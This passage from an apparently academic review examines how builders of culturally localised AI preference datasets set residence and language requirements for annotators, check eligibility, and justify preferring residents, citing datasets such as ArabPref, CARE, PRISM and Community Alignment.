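The two most common residence thresholds, ten years and half a life, admit migrants at very different ages. Someone who arrives at age a meets the first at age a + 10 and the second at age 2a. For arrival at 5, those ages are 15 and 10; for arrival at 20, they are 30 and 40; and for arrival at 35, they are 45 and 70. Under the half-life rule, the wait equals the person's age on arrival, so anyone who arrives at 33 or later cannot qualify before the age of 66.

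The rules also differ for people who leave. Someone who emigrates at 18 passes the half-life rule until the age of 36. Anyone who meets a ten-year rule that counts past residence meets it for life. A man who left South Korea in 1990 at the age of 30 would still meet the ten-year rule in 2026, although he has not lived there since smartphones were introduced. The half-life rule would have excluded him from the age of 60, which is better but still leaves 30 years in which his knowledge could have gone out of date.

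Recent emigrants are the easiest non-residents to justify including. A 28-year-old who has spent two years abroad is unlikely to have forgotten what they knew about weddings or table manners, and a rule requiring current residence excludes that knowledge. Like CARE's student annotators, however, they might be wrong about recent changes, such as how people now pay in shops.

The returnee shows the weakness of a rule based only on present location. He has spent 29 of his 40 years abroad, including all his schooling, but he meets ArabPref's main policy because he now lives in his native country. He may well know the country's customs, since people who return often have to relearn them deliberately, but the policy makes no distinction between him and a neighbour who never left.

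Whether to admit the migrant worker depends on whose preferences the builder wants. ArabPref's exception would admit a native Arabic speaker who has lived in the country for 16 years but refuse a Nepali or Bangladeshi who has lived there as long. Many people are in that position in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where most residents are foreign nationals. It seems reasonable to leave out somebody who has rarely entered a Qatari home if the question is how Qatari families receive guests. But if the question is what people in Qatar want from a chatbot, the same rule leaves out much of the population. A dataset description that says "residents" misleads readers if the builder recruited only nationals.

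The 32-year-old who arrived at 20 is a borderline case of a different kind, because she has spent her whole adult life in the country. She has rented flats, worked, paid taxes and perhaps married there, but she never went to school there and may not recognise a children's rhyme or a television programme from the 1990s. She would qualify to answer questions about both adult life and childhood under a ten-year rule, and neither under a half-life rule. A builder could instead ask her about offices and landlords, and ask someone who grew up there about nursery rhymes. Recruiting by topic takes more work than applying a single threshold, but it matches annotators to what they are likely to know, which is the reason for having a threshold.

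A lifelong resident from a linguistic minority can pass every test in the table and still be excluded by other parts of the screening. Varimalla and colleagues' three Chinese annotators had grown up speaking only Mandarin, which is true of many Chinese people but not of someone from Guangzhou who grew up speaking Cantonese at home and Mandarin at school. Zheng and colleagues chose Hindi to represent India because it has many speakers, so a lifelong resident of Chennai who speaks Tamil and English could not have joined the Indian team. Ousidhoum and colleagues avoid some of this by dividing countries by language. Singapore has separate sets for English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil, so a Tamil-speaking Singaporean counts as a local expert.

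Each condition added to a residence requirement makes it more likely that an annotator grew up with the customs most people in the country would recognise, but also excludes residents with different ones. With two annotators per country, as in Tonga and colleagues' study, this may matter little, since two people could not represent a country's variety anyway. In a dataset meant to record what residents prefer, the same conditions would make the country look more uniform than it is.

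### Whether any threshold has an empirical basis

Zheng and colleagues say that more than ten years of residence ensured deep familiarity with local contexts, but they do not explain why ten years should be enough and five should not. The other builders who set a number also report no test of it. Ten years and half a life are round figures that sound demanding, and nothing suggests that anyone derived them from data.

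Research on migration offers some guidance, although it was not designed to assess residence requirements. *Muslim Integration into Western Cultures* (Norris and Inglehart, 2012) used survey data to compare the social values of Muslim migrants in Western countries with those of people in their countries of origin and destination. On average, the migrants' values lay roughly midway between the two, which suggests that both residence and origin matter. But people who choose to emigrate may already have differed from their compatriots before they left, so living in the new country may not explain all of the difference.

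In *Evidence for a Sensitive Period for Acculturation*, Cheung, Chudek and Heine (2011) surveyed people who had moved from Hong Kong to Vancouver at different ages and had lived there for different lengths of time. Those who had arrived young identified more strongly with Canadian culture the longer they had lived there, but extra years made no detectable difference among those who had arrived later. Identification with Chinese culture did not vary with age on arrival or time in Canada.

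If that result holds more widely, the half-life rule is better justified than the ten-year rule because it gives more weight to arriving young. Typical adult migrants would also never identify with the new country the way those who arrived in childhood do, however long they stayed. The finding about Chinese culture is mildly encouraging for builders who use emigrants as annotators, since it suggests that attachment to the country of origin can survive a long absence.

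This study warrants some caution because it covers one group of migrants in one city and relies on self-reported identification. Annotators also need things other than identification, such as knowledge of customs or the ability to predict what neighbours would find rude. An adult newcomer to China can learn within weeks not to call an older colleague by her bare first name, and still think the custom silly decades later. A few years of residence might be enough for factual questions and norm reports, meaning statements of what a country considers appropriate. But if the task is to collect annotators' own values, ten years might be too few, and perhaps no threshold would be enough.

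Builders could test a threshold by recruiting, say, 50 people with two years in a country, 50 with ten, 50 with twenty and 50 lifelong residents. They would show everyone the same prompts and responses and measure how closely each group of migrants agreed with the lifelong residents. If agreement stopped rising after five years, a ten-year rule would exclude people without improving agreement. If agreement was still rising at twenty years, the rule would be too weak. The test should also separate people by age on arrival, because someone with twenty years in a country may have arrived at age 3 or 43.

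Existing datasets can't show whether screening annotators by residence helps, because their annotators' residence histories vary too little. PRISM has too few migrants in any one country, Macaron has only one annotator with less than 20 years' residence, and the VideoNorms annotators had all lived in their countries since birth. Stricter screening reduces this variation, which makes the effect of screening harder to measure.

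### How builders check residence

The reliability of a residence threshold depends on the information used to apply it. This usually comes from annotators themselves, through screening questions such as those that Varimalla and colleagues used. Self-report is cheap and often the only way to learn about a person's past, since hardly any employer or platform records where someone lived as a child. But annotators can easily give wrong answers because they rush, misunderstand the question or want the paid work.

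Researchers can check annotators' answers against platform records. Havaldar and colleagues compared what annotators wrote about their background with the nationality listed on Prolific. This catches inconsistent answers, but unless the platform has checked a document, both answers come from the same person. Ousidhoum and colleagues used Prolific's demographic data for Japanese, French and Australian English, which have many speakers on the platform. For languages with few speakers there, the researcher in charge of each language recruited people directly. A researcher who knows an annotator personally can have better evidence of their life history than a database provides, but recruiting this way relies on one person's acquaintances.

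PRISM shows that records can be wrong without anyone intending to deceive. Outside Britain and the United States, Kirk and colleagues recruited through 33 studies, each open to workers from one country according to Prolific's records. The survey then asked participants again where they were born and where they lived. Some gave countries that had no study, a mismatch that only the repeated question revealed. Kirk and colleagues mention outdated or incorrect Prolific details as one cause, and they kept these people in the dataset. Participants reported living in 38 countries, but the studies covered at most 35, so at least three countries entered the dataset this way.

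Some platforms and vendors also check network location. Every device connects to the internet through a numerical address, and commercial databases estimate where each address is. This shows roughly where a connection appears to come from at that moment, but not how long the person has lived there. It can also misplace travellers, people near borders and anyone whose employer routes its traffic through another country. People can also disguise their location. Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues (2020), in *The Shape of and Solutions to the MTurk Quality Crisis*, examined 38 studies that had used Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk and found respondents who had done so to enter studies closed to them. The practice was not new but had increased, and these respondents gave markedly worse data than others.

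PRISM's consent form promised participants that the researchers would not collect their IP addresses, which ruled out one check on location. The choice was defensible because Kirk and colleagues asked participants about politics, religion and other controversial subjects, and people who doubt their anonymity may soften their answers. A dataset builder who collects more proof of residence may therefore get less candid preferences, particularly in countries where expressing some opinions is dangerous.

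Identity documents are stronger evidence, but different documents establish different facts. A passport establishes nationality and usually birthplace, but its holder may have lived elsewhere for decades. A residence permit or household bill is better evidence of a current address. None of these documents proves that a person has spent half their life in a country. A check at registration also can't establish who uses the account later. If the holder sells it or lends it to a relative abroad, someone else's work is recorded under the verified identity. Repeating the check during a project would reduce this risk, but it adds cost and requires the platform to store more sensitive data.

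When a builder hires a company to find annotators, as Liang and colleagues did for ArabPref, the contract can require the company to carry out these checks. Users of the finished dataset then rely on assurances that the builder may not have verified either. Suppliers could also commit fraud. In April 2025 the US Department of Justice announced charges against eight people accused of billing clients about $10 million for fraudulent market-research data. The case concerned surveys, but suppliers of preference data also sell answers from people the buyer never meets.

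Another approach is to test what annotators know. Ousidhoum and colleagues set a qualifying test of 30 questions. Tonga and colleagues hid five items with known answers in each set and required annotators to get at least four right. ArabPref's reviewers had to reach 80 per cent on similar hidden items when they checked its multiple-choice questions. A knowledge test can admit a well-informed emigrant and reject an inattentive resident, which is what a builder wants for factual questions. But it works only if the builder already has reliable answers for the country and the annotators answer for themselves, and it cannot show whether someone's values are typical of that country.

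### Annotators who use AI

An annotator who lives in Rabat but pastes in a chatbot's answer meets the residence requirement without contributing anything Moroccan. Ousidhoum and colleagues told their annotators not to use language models or search engines, and ArabPref's reviewers had a similar instruction about chatbots. Kirk and colleagues discouraged participants from submitting model-written text.

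Such instructions are necessary because the temptation is strong. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. Using typing records and a program trained to recognise machine-written text, they estimated that 33 to 46 per cent had used a language model. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, asked research participants, and 34 per cent said they had used such tools to help answer open-ended questions. The tasks and populations differ, so the figures don't show whether the practice was growing. Both studies concern written answers in English, and the share could be higher or lower among annotators who choose between responses in other languages.

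The same study compared answers people had written before ChatGPT existed with language models' answers to the same questions. The models' answers were more alike and more positive, especially when they described social groups. In a culturally localised dataset, model-written answers would hide disagreement among residents and replace local knowledge with whatever the model already contained. A developer who trained on the data would then be reinforcing a model's existing assumptions while labelling them as a country's preferences.

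Annotators who submit a chatbot's answers as their own damage the data more in some countries than in others. In SemEval-2026 Task 7, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 matched local speakers' short answers on 81 per cent of the Singaporean questions in Mandarin, but only 31 per cent of the Moroccan questions in Arabic. Exact-match scoring will have counted some reasonable answers as wrong, and newer models probably do better. Still, the gap suggests undisclosed AI use would corrupt the Moroccan data far more than the Singaporean. It would also be easier to detect in the Moroccan data, because an annotator who relied on the model would fail more of the hidden items.

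Attention checks alone no longer give much protection. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that answered surveys as if it were a person. It passed 99.8 per cent of standard attention checks in 6,000 trials. Poor answers helped reveal false locations in Kennedy and colleagues' study, but a person with a false location and a capable model could now submit fluent, consistent answers about a country they have never visited.

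Some dataset builders openly use AI to write drafts and ask residents to correct them. For *CULTIVAR*, GPT-5.5 rewrote each English sentence and its translation to suit the new place, for example by replacing names of people and institutions, and the annotator could accept, edit or reject the result. On average, annotators accepted 70 per cent of the drafts without changes. The person covering Filipino in the Philippines kept 193 of 200 drafts, while the one covering Hindi in Germany kept only one. The model's drafts may have been better for the Philippines than for Hindi-speaking Germany, or the Hindi annotator may have been more exacting. With one person per place, nobody can tell. When checking multiple-choice questions, the ArabPref team flagged batches in which reviewers accepted everything or changed very little, and examined them by hand. That can expose a careless reviewer, but a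 careful reviewer would also accept most drafts if they were good.

An annotator's use of AI is harder to detect in preference data than in written answers, because a choice between two responses leaves no text to inspect. Community Alignment's builders could look for signs of AI use in annotators' written explanations, but most of the dataset's comparisons have no explanation.

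## What a language requirement adds

Dataset builders add a language requirement to exclude people who meet the residence rule but don't know the language well enough to judge replies in it. For example, a software engineer who has lived in Tokyo for twelve years but works in English could pass a ten-year residence rule. If she compared two Japanese replies to a grieving colleague, she might understand both but miss that one is far too familiar. Many annotators also have to meet an English requirement, because they need enough English to do the work.

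### What annotators need the language for

An annotator has to at least understand both responses. Someone who misses a "not" in a paragraph about visa rules may choose the false answer, and the model will be trained on that choice like any other.

Tone is harder to judge than content. Guo and colleagues give the example of *laowai*, an informal Chinese word for a foreigner. They say language models often explain it as disrespectful, though it is typically neutral. A learner who had met the word only in a textbook would have little basis for judging which description is right.

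Many languages also make a writer choose a level of respect where English doesn't. French has *tu* and *vous*, and Japanese verbs change form depending on the relationship between speaker and listener. ArabPref's topics include honorifics such as Sheikh and Hajji, and the custom of addressing a parent as Abu or Umm ("father of" or "mother of") followed by a child's name. A response can give sound advice and still address the user wrongly, and an annotator who reads it in English translation may miss the mistake.

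Other ArabPref topics depend on implied meaning, such as indirect speech that saves face, or the ritual of refusing a gift so the giver can offer it again. *Inshallah* ("God willing") can express a sincere intention or a gentle refusal, and an annotator who knows only the literal meaning could mistake a refusal for a promise.

Finally, annotators need to distinguish grammatical errors from culturally inappropriate behaviour. A request in Japanese might be blunt because the model can't form the polite verb or because it has misjudged the relationship, and a developer would correct these faults differently. Liang and colleagues had GPT-4o score answers from 1 to 5 for cultural appropriateness and, separately, for "literacy", meaning fluency and grammar. After they trained the small model Qwen-2.5-7B to imitate preferred answers from ArabPref and CARE, its literacy score in Arabic fell from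 3.98 to 2.60, while its cultural score rose slightly from 3.89 to 3.94. A choice between two responses can't record the two qualities separately, so an annotator who chose the original model's answer for its better Arabic would appear to find it more culturally appropriate too.

### Native speakers, tested proficiency and dialect

A native speaker is usually someone who learned a language in early childhood, from family or neighbours. Tested proficiency is an exam result, often reported on a scale such as the Common European Framework's six levels, from A1 to C2. Dialect competence is the ability to understand and judge the variety that people in a particular place or group use, which may have its own vocabulary and rules of politeness.

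For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues confirmed that annotators in the United States, France, Italy and Brazil were native speakers of English, French, Italian and Portuguese respectively. Native status is easy to ask about, and people who grew up with a language usually have a good ear for its tone. The main objection is that native status describes a person's childhood, while builders use it to measure present ability. Most definitions would include a woman who spoke Arabic with her parents in Lyon until she was six and has lived in French ever since, though she may be unable to write a formal letter in Arabic. They would exclude a man who moved to Cairo at 15 and has taught in Arabic for thirty years. The label also works badly for people who grew up with several languages, and builders may apply it unevenly. For example, a recruiter may not accept an Indian or Nigerian who has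 used English since nursery school as a native speaker.

Language exams measure ability directly, but they mostly cover the standard language. Someone can reach the top level in Italian without being able to tell whether a Neapolitan is joking. A dataset builder who mainly needs annotators to read accurately would do better with an exam. For judgements of tone, it would help to ask where and with whom the annotator uses the language now.

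Even native speakers have gaps in their knowledge. Guo and colleagues asked native speakers whether they knew the answers to CARE's questions without looking them up. For questions about proverbs, slang and literature, Chinese speakers said they knew 56 per cent of the answers, Japanese speakers 23 per cent and Arabic speakers 20 per cent.

### Where language and country diverge

A language requirement can substitute for a country requirement only where language and country roughly coincide, as they do in Japan. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026), a review of more than 50 papers, concludes that a model's coverage of languages and its competence in cultures often diverge. Culture also varies within a language, by dialect, level of formality and the way people mix languages.

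Arabic has more than 400 million speakers in 22 countries, so fluency does not show whether an annotator knows Moroccan or Omani manners. ArabPref's country-by-country design addresses this, but its Arabic text is all in Modern Standard Arabic, while nearly everyone grows up speaking a local dialect. A Moroccan and an Iraqi who each speak their own dialect may struggle to understand each other. One of ArabPref's 200 topics is switching between urban and rural dialects, which the dataset can only describe because it has no dialect text. Liang and colleagues leave dialects and language mixing to future work. For now, a Moroccan who asks about a wedding invitation in dialect, with some French mixed in, might get advice that suits Morocco but is written in stiff, formal Arabic.

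People learn Modern Standard Arabic at school, so even native Arabic speakers' ability to judge it depends partly on their education. In Somalia, Djibouti and the Comoros, which all belong to the Arab League, most people grow up speaking another language, such as Somali, Afar or Comorian. Requiring annotators there to be native Arabic speakers would exclude most lifelong residents.

India has the opposite problem, with many languages in one country. Zhang and colleagues did not require native speakers there, and assigned each annotator to Hindi or English, whichever the person knew better. About 26 per cent of the Indian annotators, or some 310 people, were in the dataset's "Dravidian" category. Dravidian languages, which include Tamil and Telugu, are mainly southern, and the team says it sometimes used language as a stand-in for ethnicity. Most of these annotators therefore probably judged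 responses in a second or third language. So, probably, did many of the 64 per cent in the "Indo-Aryan" category, which covers speakers of Bengali, Marathi and Gujarati as well as Hindi.

These annotators' choices are good evidence of what they want from a chatbot in English or Hindi, and many Indians use chatbots in English. But they are weak evidence of how a reply in Tamil should address a grandmother. The team's separate survey of 3,000 Indians has the same limit, since half the respondents saw Hindi and half saw English. Adding Tamil, Telugu, Bengali and Marathi would have required four more translations of every ready-made prompt and a model that writes well in all four languages.

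### English as a second requirement

For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues explicitly recruited only English speakers, although the participants were born in 75 countries. The instructions invited people to raise subjects on which their own community or country would disagree, but by Zhang and colleagues' count, only 1 per cent of the dataset's comparisons are in a language other than English. When a Mexican participant compares two English answers about a quarrel with her mother-in-law, her ratings can't show whether she would want *tú* or *usted*, because English uses "you" for both. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their sample skews White, Western and educated.

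In ArabPref the language requirement is easier to miss. Reviewers had to read English because they made their cultural judgements on the English text. The later check of the Arabic covered only fluency and faithfulness to the English. Someone in Nouakchott who knew Mauritanian customs well but read only Arabic and French could not have made the cultural judgements.

Community Alignment's annotators read their instructions and wrote their explanations in English, and the data-labelling company screened them for some proficiency in it. A French or Italian annotator therefore needed English as well as the language of the responses. Zhang and colleagues warn that the resulting preferences may not represent places or groups in which people speak no English.

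Requiring English tends to select for education and class, because people whose families don't speak it at home mostly learn it through long schooling, university, office work or travel. In India, parents who can afford it often pay for private schools that teach in English. A project that requires English can therefore recruit a consultant in Milan or Mumbai more easily than a retired factory worker in either city. Zhang and colleagues think the rule may have made it harder to recruit less educated people outside English-speaking countries. But it can't fully explain their sample's high level of education, because the American annotators, for whom English was no obstacle, were highly educated too.

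English speakers may also differ from their neighbours in ways that education doesn't capture. They can read foreign news and forums, and may have grown used to the manner of American chatbots. Community Alignment can't show whether this affects their choices, because it has no annotators who don't speak English for comparison.

Removing the language requirement would make quality control more expensive, but some of the changes would cost little. The team had already paid professional translators for more than a thousand prompts, so translating a page or two of instructions would have added almost nothing to the cost. The attention tests don't depend on English.

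The explanations are harder to replace. The company would need auditors who read French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, and it would have to ensure that a "medium" explanation in Hindi met the same standard as one in Italian. Bilingual auditors could check this by grading a shared sample. Machine translation would be cheaper and is probably good enough to distinguish a real reason from filler, but it would also remove the odd or repeated wording that helps auditors notice pasted text.

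The existing rule may also exclude good annotators. An Italian who gives thin reasons in English might give full ones in Italian. Another might write in Italian and paste in a machine translation, which could look like AI-written feedback. Both could have been removed under the project's rules even if they had judged the Italian responses carefully. For a dataset meant to represent whole countries, it seems worth the extra cost to let annotators explain their judgments in the language of the responses, with machine translation for a first check and a human reader for doubtful cases.

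### The same question in two languages

Many annotators know English, but an experiment by Guo and colleagues gives some idea of what would be lost by collecting everything in it. They translated CARE's Chinese, Arabic and Japanese questions and reference answers into English, then tested language models, not annotators, on both versions. The models generally scored higher in the local language. The advantage was clearer for Chinese than for Arabic or Japanese. It was especially large for proverbs, slang and literature, and smaller for everyday common sense.

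The team's explanation is that people rarely describe everyday habits in their own language, because everyone around them already knows those habits. Foreigners notice the same habits, ask about them and write down the answers, often in English. To examine this, Guo and colleagues searched Google for each question in both languages, had GPT-4o score the main text of the top ten pages, and kept the best score. Local-language searches found better material on cultural entities, opinions and literacy, while English searches did better on social norms and everyday commonsense, including the question about the time on a Chinese cinema ticket.

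The search results make the explanation plausible, since models learn largely from web pages. But many of CARE's questions on norms and commonsense came from posts about culture shock, so people had already discussed these subjects online, sometimes in English. Customs that no foreigner has written about might show the opposite pattern. Translation may also account for part of the literacy gap, because a question about a Chinese proverb can lose its point in English.

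ArabPref's multiple-choice benchmark produced the reverse result. All six models that Liang and colleagues compared in both languages were more accurate in English, by margins from 1.1 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 to 10.2 for Jais-adapted-7B, a model built for Arabic. They suggest that English is better represented in the models' pretraining data. On both datasets, the models also tended to do better in the language the questions were first written in, which was the local language for most of CARE's questions and English for ArabPref's. Bagheri Nezhad describes a related problem, in which tests translated from English keep the assumptions of their source.

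Translating preference data doesn't appear to add much local content either. Liang and colleagues trained each of three models separately on ArabPref's English pairs and on its Arabic pairs. All three scored 0.06 to 0.14 points higher on Arabic answers after the English training, on the five-point scale. These differences are too small to show that English training works better, but they provide no evidence that putting the same material into Arabic added local content.

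The language of a request can also change the values in the answer. When Zhang and colleagues put everyday requests to 21 models, the English answers leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression. The French, Italian and Portuguese answers leaned that way less strongly, and in Hindi some models moved towards tradition and security. Two Indian annotators who make the same request, one in Hindi and one in English, may therefore have different sets of responses to choose from.

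## The reasons for preferring annotators who live in the country

A developer who needs people to judge responses in Japanese could find many native speakers in Los Angeles or São Paulo. Requiring them to live in Japan makes recruitment harder, so the requirement needs a reason other than language. The three main possible reasons are that residents know things nobody has written down, that their knowledge is up to date, and that the resulting system will affect them.

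### Knowledge that nobody writes down

At its strongest, the argument from knowledge runs as follows.

1. Many everyday practices are so obvious to the people who follow them that nobody writes them down.
2. Language models learn about a country almost entirely from text, as do most researchers who have never been there.
3. Models and outside researchers will therefore get some of these practices wrong, without knowing which.
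4. People who live in the country meet the practices daily and can recognise a wrong answer when they see one.
5. So the people who judge responses about everyday life should live in the country.

CARE, by Guo and colleagues, provides a partial test. The table compares the share of answers that native speakers said they knew with the scores GPT-4o gave to the best web page for each question and to the answers of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. Each cell gives the figures for Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, in that order.

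| Kind of question | Answers native speakers said they knew | Best web page (out of 10) | DeepSeek-V3 (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social norms | 96%, 100%, 87% | 2.7, 2.3, 2.6 | 9.0, 8.7, 8.9 |
| Everyday commonsense | 100%, 90%, 93% | 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | 9.2, 8.0, 9.1 |
| Opinion | 53%, 90%, 87% | 4.5, 3.1, 2.8 | 9.3, 8.2, 8.9 |
| Cultural entities | 50%, 70%, 17% | 5.6, 5.9, 3.4 | 9.0, 7.9, 7.7 |
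| Literacy | 56%, 20%, 23% | 6.5, 7.2, 3.0 | 9.3, 7.4, 7.8 |

The first two columns fit the argument. Native speakers said they knew 87 to 100 per cent of the answers about norms and everyday commonsense, where web pages scored 3.0 or less. On cultural entities they knew only 17 to 70 per cent, and web pages scored much higher for Chinese and Arab culture. To check the history of a rice wine, a model builder would do better to hire a careful researcher than an arbitrary resident of Shanghai.

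There is reason to discount the contrast, however, because the speakers only reported whether they knew an answer, and Guo and colleagues do not describe testing whether they did. The sample may also have been small. The percentages fit 30 questions per category, the size used in CARE's test sets, and if so, a single question would move a figure by about three points.

A bigger problem is that CARE's own annotators wrote 72 per cent (454 of 629) of its questions on norms and commonsense in the three cultures, while 97 per cent (774 of 800) of those on cultural entities came from datasets that other people had written. People who write questions about daily life in their own country tend to choose ones they can answer, and their compatriots can probably answer them too. Some of the difference between norms and entities may therefore reflect who wrote the questions.

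The last column is hard to reconcile with the second and third premises. A model trained on text could not have scored about 9 out of 10 on Chinese and Japanese norms if nobody had written these practices down. The low web scores show only that a single page rarely answers such a question directly. A model can piece the answer together from novels, forum arguments and foreigners' complaints. Newer models probably score higher.

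A defender of the argument can reply that models still make mistakes, even about documented customs. Liang and colleagues tested models on ArabPref's multiple-choice questions, which came from English-language sources and were checked by residents. The best model, Qwen3.6-Plus, answered 80.5 per cent correctly in English and 76.5 per cent in Arabic. Written collections also contain errors. Guo and colleagues found that one existing dataset described drinking soup after the main dish as common in China, which they considered inaccurate or too general. The defender can therefore weaken the first premise without losing much. The argument only requires that written accounts of everyday life are patchy and sometimes wrong, and that someone has to be able to tell when they are.

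CARE supports a residence requirement least on the fourth premise. Its native speakers were living abroad or had previously done so. Their near-perfect scores on norms suggest that people who grew up in a country still know its everyday customs after they leave, but not that an annotator has to live there now.

### What the rejected drafts show

ArabPref comes closer to testing whether residents catch mistakes, because almost all its reviewers lived in the country they were judging. They rejected 15.25 per cent of the English test pairs that Gemini had drafted. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewers did not just approve the drafts automatically, and that seems right.

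The published total doesn't separate reviewers' reasons, so it doesn't show what share of drafts only a local could have corrected. Reviewers also had to reject pairs that were irrelevant, neutral or misclassified, and an attentive outsider could see, for example, that a sentence about taxi fares has nothing to do with table manners.

The rejections were also uneven across countries. Somalia and Djibouti supplied 7 per cent of the pairs but a third of the rejections; in the other 20 countries, the rejection rate was about 11 per cent. Neither country is on the team's list of web sources, which fits the idea that a model's drafts are worst where source text is scarce. But Oman isn't on the list either, and the Omani reviewers rejected almost nothing. Perhaps CultureBank covered Oman well, or the Omani reviewers were more lenient.

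Nobody gave the same pairs to Somalis in Minneapolis or Djiboutians in Paris. If they had rejected the same ones as annotators living in Somalia and Djibouti, that would be a reason to hire Somalis and Djiboutians wherever they live.

People who answer from experience need checking too. *The GaoYao Benchmark* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended an evaluation benchmark of everyday cultural questions to 34 cultures. For each of the 18 new cultures, three native annotators gave short answers from their own lives, without search engines or AI. They could also mark a question as having no clear answer, a sensible option that most preference interfaces lack. The team then discarded about 41 per cent of the raw data across all 34 cultures. Much of this was harmless duplication, such as "Mum" and "Mother", but some of it was wrong. For example, one answer to a question about where German mothers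 recover after childbirth was *Wochenbett*, which is the recovery period, not a place.

### What people notice after living elsewhere

The first premise of the knowledge argument is that some practices are too obvious to write down. Such practices may also be too obvious for the people who follow them to notice, which is a reason against using lifelong residents as annotators. Guo and colleagues therefore had people with experience abroad write new questions on norms and commonsense.

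Experience of living in another country matters more for writing questions than for judging responses. A question writer has to think of the practice in the first place, which gives people who have lived in two countries a clear advantage. Judging a response mostly requires recognising the practice. A woman who has never left Osaka may never have thought about where guests leave their shoes, but she will notice at once if a response tells guests to keep their shoes on when they come in.

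She might still miss an omission. A response that covers gifts and greetings but doesn't mention shoes may look complete to her, because nobody she knows would need to be told about them. The omission wouldn't matter to a Japanese user, but it could embarrass a visitor. It therefore makes sense to have people with experience abroad write prompts and judge advice for foreigners, and to rely more on ordinary residents for responses to other residents.

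Some projects need annotators who know two cultures well. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 626 images with questions to test how AI models judge food, clothing and buildings from the United States and mainland China. Five American and five Chinese annotators rated each image, for example on how good a meal looked, placed it on a scale from Chinese to American, and estimated how likely someone from the other culture was to understand their rating. The last two tasks depended on knowing both countries, so the team required annotators to be fluent in both cultures. Varimalla and colleagues studied the same two countries but used people who had grown up with one language and one culture.

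The two groups in *Jury Duty* agreed closely on which culture an image belonged to but disagreed about how good it was. Their average ratings differed by 1.77 points on a five-point scale, and by 2.89 points for Chinese food. In one of the paper's examples, Americans associate convenience-store meals with poor quality, while people in mainland China associate them with fresh, reliable cooking.

Lee and colleagues warn that their recruitment rule has probably made this gap smaller than it would be between people who know only one culture. This is plausible, since a Chinese annotator who knows how Americans see convenience-store food may rate it a little lower than one who doesn't. But the team deliberately included images on which the groups would split, which made the gap larger. The 1.77-point gap is therefore a poor estimate of how much Americans and Chinese people differ in general.

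The warning matters more for preference data than for a benchmark. A builder who wants to capture how Chinese preferences differ from American ones, but recruits only people who feel at home in both countries, will lose part of that difference before training starts.

### Knowledge that goes out of date

Developers who want a model to give current answers should prefer annotators who live in the country, even for knowledge that is written down. Prices, slang, institutions and manners change, and users want to know how things are now. Residents learn about many changes without trying, because they pay the new fare or hear a teenager use the new word. Emigrants are less likely to come across these changes. The longer they have been away, the more of their knowledge is out of date, and they may not realise which parts.

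In June 2023, for example, South Korea adopted the international way of counting age for most legal and administrative purposes, replacing a traditional system that made everyone a year or two older. A Korean who emigrated in 2015 has probably heard about this, because it made news worldwide. She is less likely to know whether colleagues now give their ages differently when they work out who should speak politely to whom. Annotation instructions can make the problem worse. Havaldar and colleagues told annotators to think of the culture they grew up in, which for a 50-year-old means the culture of the 1980s and 1990s.

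Emigrants can, however, keep up with the culture of the country they left. Lee and colleagues set no minimum period of residence, but required annotators to spend at least ten hours a week on the country's social media as a sign that they still took part in its culture. This may be a better test than an address for knowledge of slang, memes and celebrity gossip, since many residents over 60 would fail it. It is a worse one for things people rarely post about, such as how long a landlord takes to return a deposit. The social media requirement also favours young people, and all ten of the team's annotators were between 24 and 30.

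A more serious difficulty is that the data go out of date, just as an emigrant's knowledge does. If a resident judges a set of responses in 2024 and a developer is still training on those judgements in 2029, the knowledge in them is five years old. New judgements made in 2028 by someone who emigrated in 2026 would contain knowledge that was three years old in 2029. Requiring current residents makes little sense for a dataset that nobody plans to update. Bagheri Nezhad includes the maintenance of cultural resources among the things researchers should plan for and report, and Liang and colleagues hope to track how preferences change over time.

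Builders could also limit the residence requirement to questions whose answers change quickly. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), an audit of benchmark questions, annotators marked whether each of 500 items was time-sensitive and, separately, whether it required cultural knowledge. With labels like these, a builder could send questions about rents and payment apps to people who live in the country, and let emigrants help with proverbs and wedding customs. Some mistakes would remain, because an emigrant who marks a custom as stable may not know it has changed.

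### A say in how the system behaves

The argument from standing has nothing to do with accuracy. It can be put in four steps.

1. People whose lives a system will affect have a claim to some say in how it behaves.
2. A model built for a country will affect the people who live there, including many who never use it but deal with employers, teachers and officials who do.
3. Choosing between responses is one way of having a say.
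4. So builders should give residents a part in those choices.

The difference between this argument and the other two would be clear if a program could predict every Kenyan's choices perfectly. The builder would not need Kenyan annotators for their knowledge, current or otherwise, but many people would still think it wrong to leave Kenyans out, just as an accurate opinion poll would not justify cancelling an election.

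Choosing annotators by standing also changes who should be included. A Bangladeshi electrician in Doha who will have to deal with a Qatari chatbot when he renews his permit has a better claim to be an annotator than a Qatari who settled in London twenty years ago. The argument from standing therefore gives little support to a rule that admits only nationals.

One objection to preferring residents is that a model's answers also affect people who live elsewhere. Someone in Paris who asks an Arabic-language model how to write to her grandmother in Tunis has an interest in the answer, as does her grandmother. The objection seems correct, so a builder has to decide whom the model is for before deciding who should judge it. Residents are the natural judges of a system that a government offers to its own population, but they are only some of the people who should judge a general Arabic model.

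The third premise is weaker. ArabPref's reviewers could accept or reject a pair, but they could not add one or change the topics. A contractor chose the reviewers, and nobody in Oman or Tunisia asked them to speak for the country. Calling this a say in how the model behaves overstates their role, which is closer to that of a taste tester for a soft-drinks company that decides how much the tester's opinion counts.

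Defenders can answer that a small part is better than none, and that it can grow. Bagheri Nezhad points to two projects, HESEIA and SAFARI, in which community members helped design resources for testing models. Their involvement changed which stereotypes, harms and everyday situations the resources covered. He also argues that local participation matters for more than ethical reasons, because it changes what researchers can validly claim to have measured. But these examples support letting residents help choose the questions, which is much more than most residence requirements offer.

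A majority of residents might also prefer responses that harm some of their neighbours. In some places, for example, most annotators might choose the answer that tells a wife with a violent husband to be patient. The argument from standing gives people, including the wife, a claim to be heard, but it doesn't oblige the builder to train on the majority's choice.

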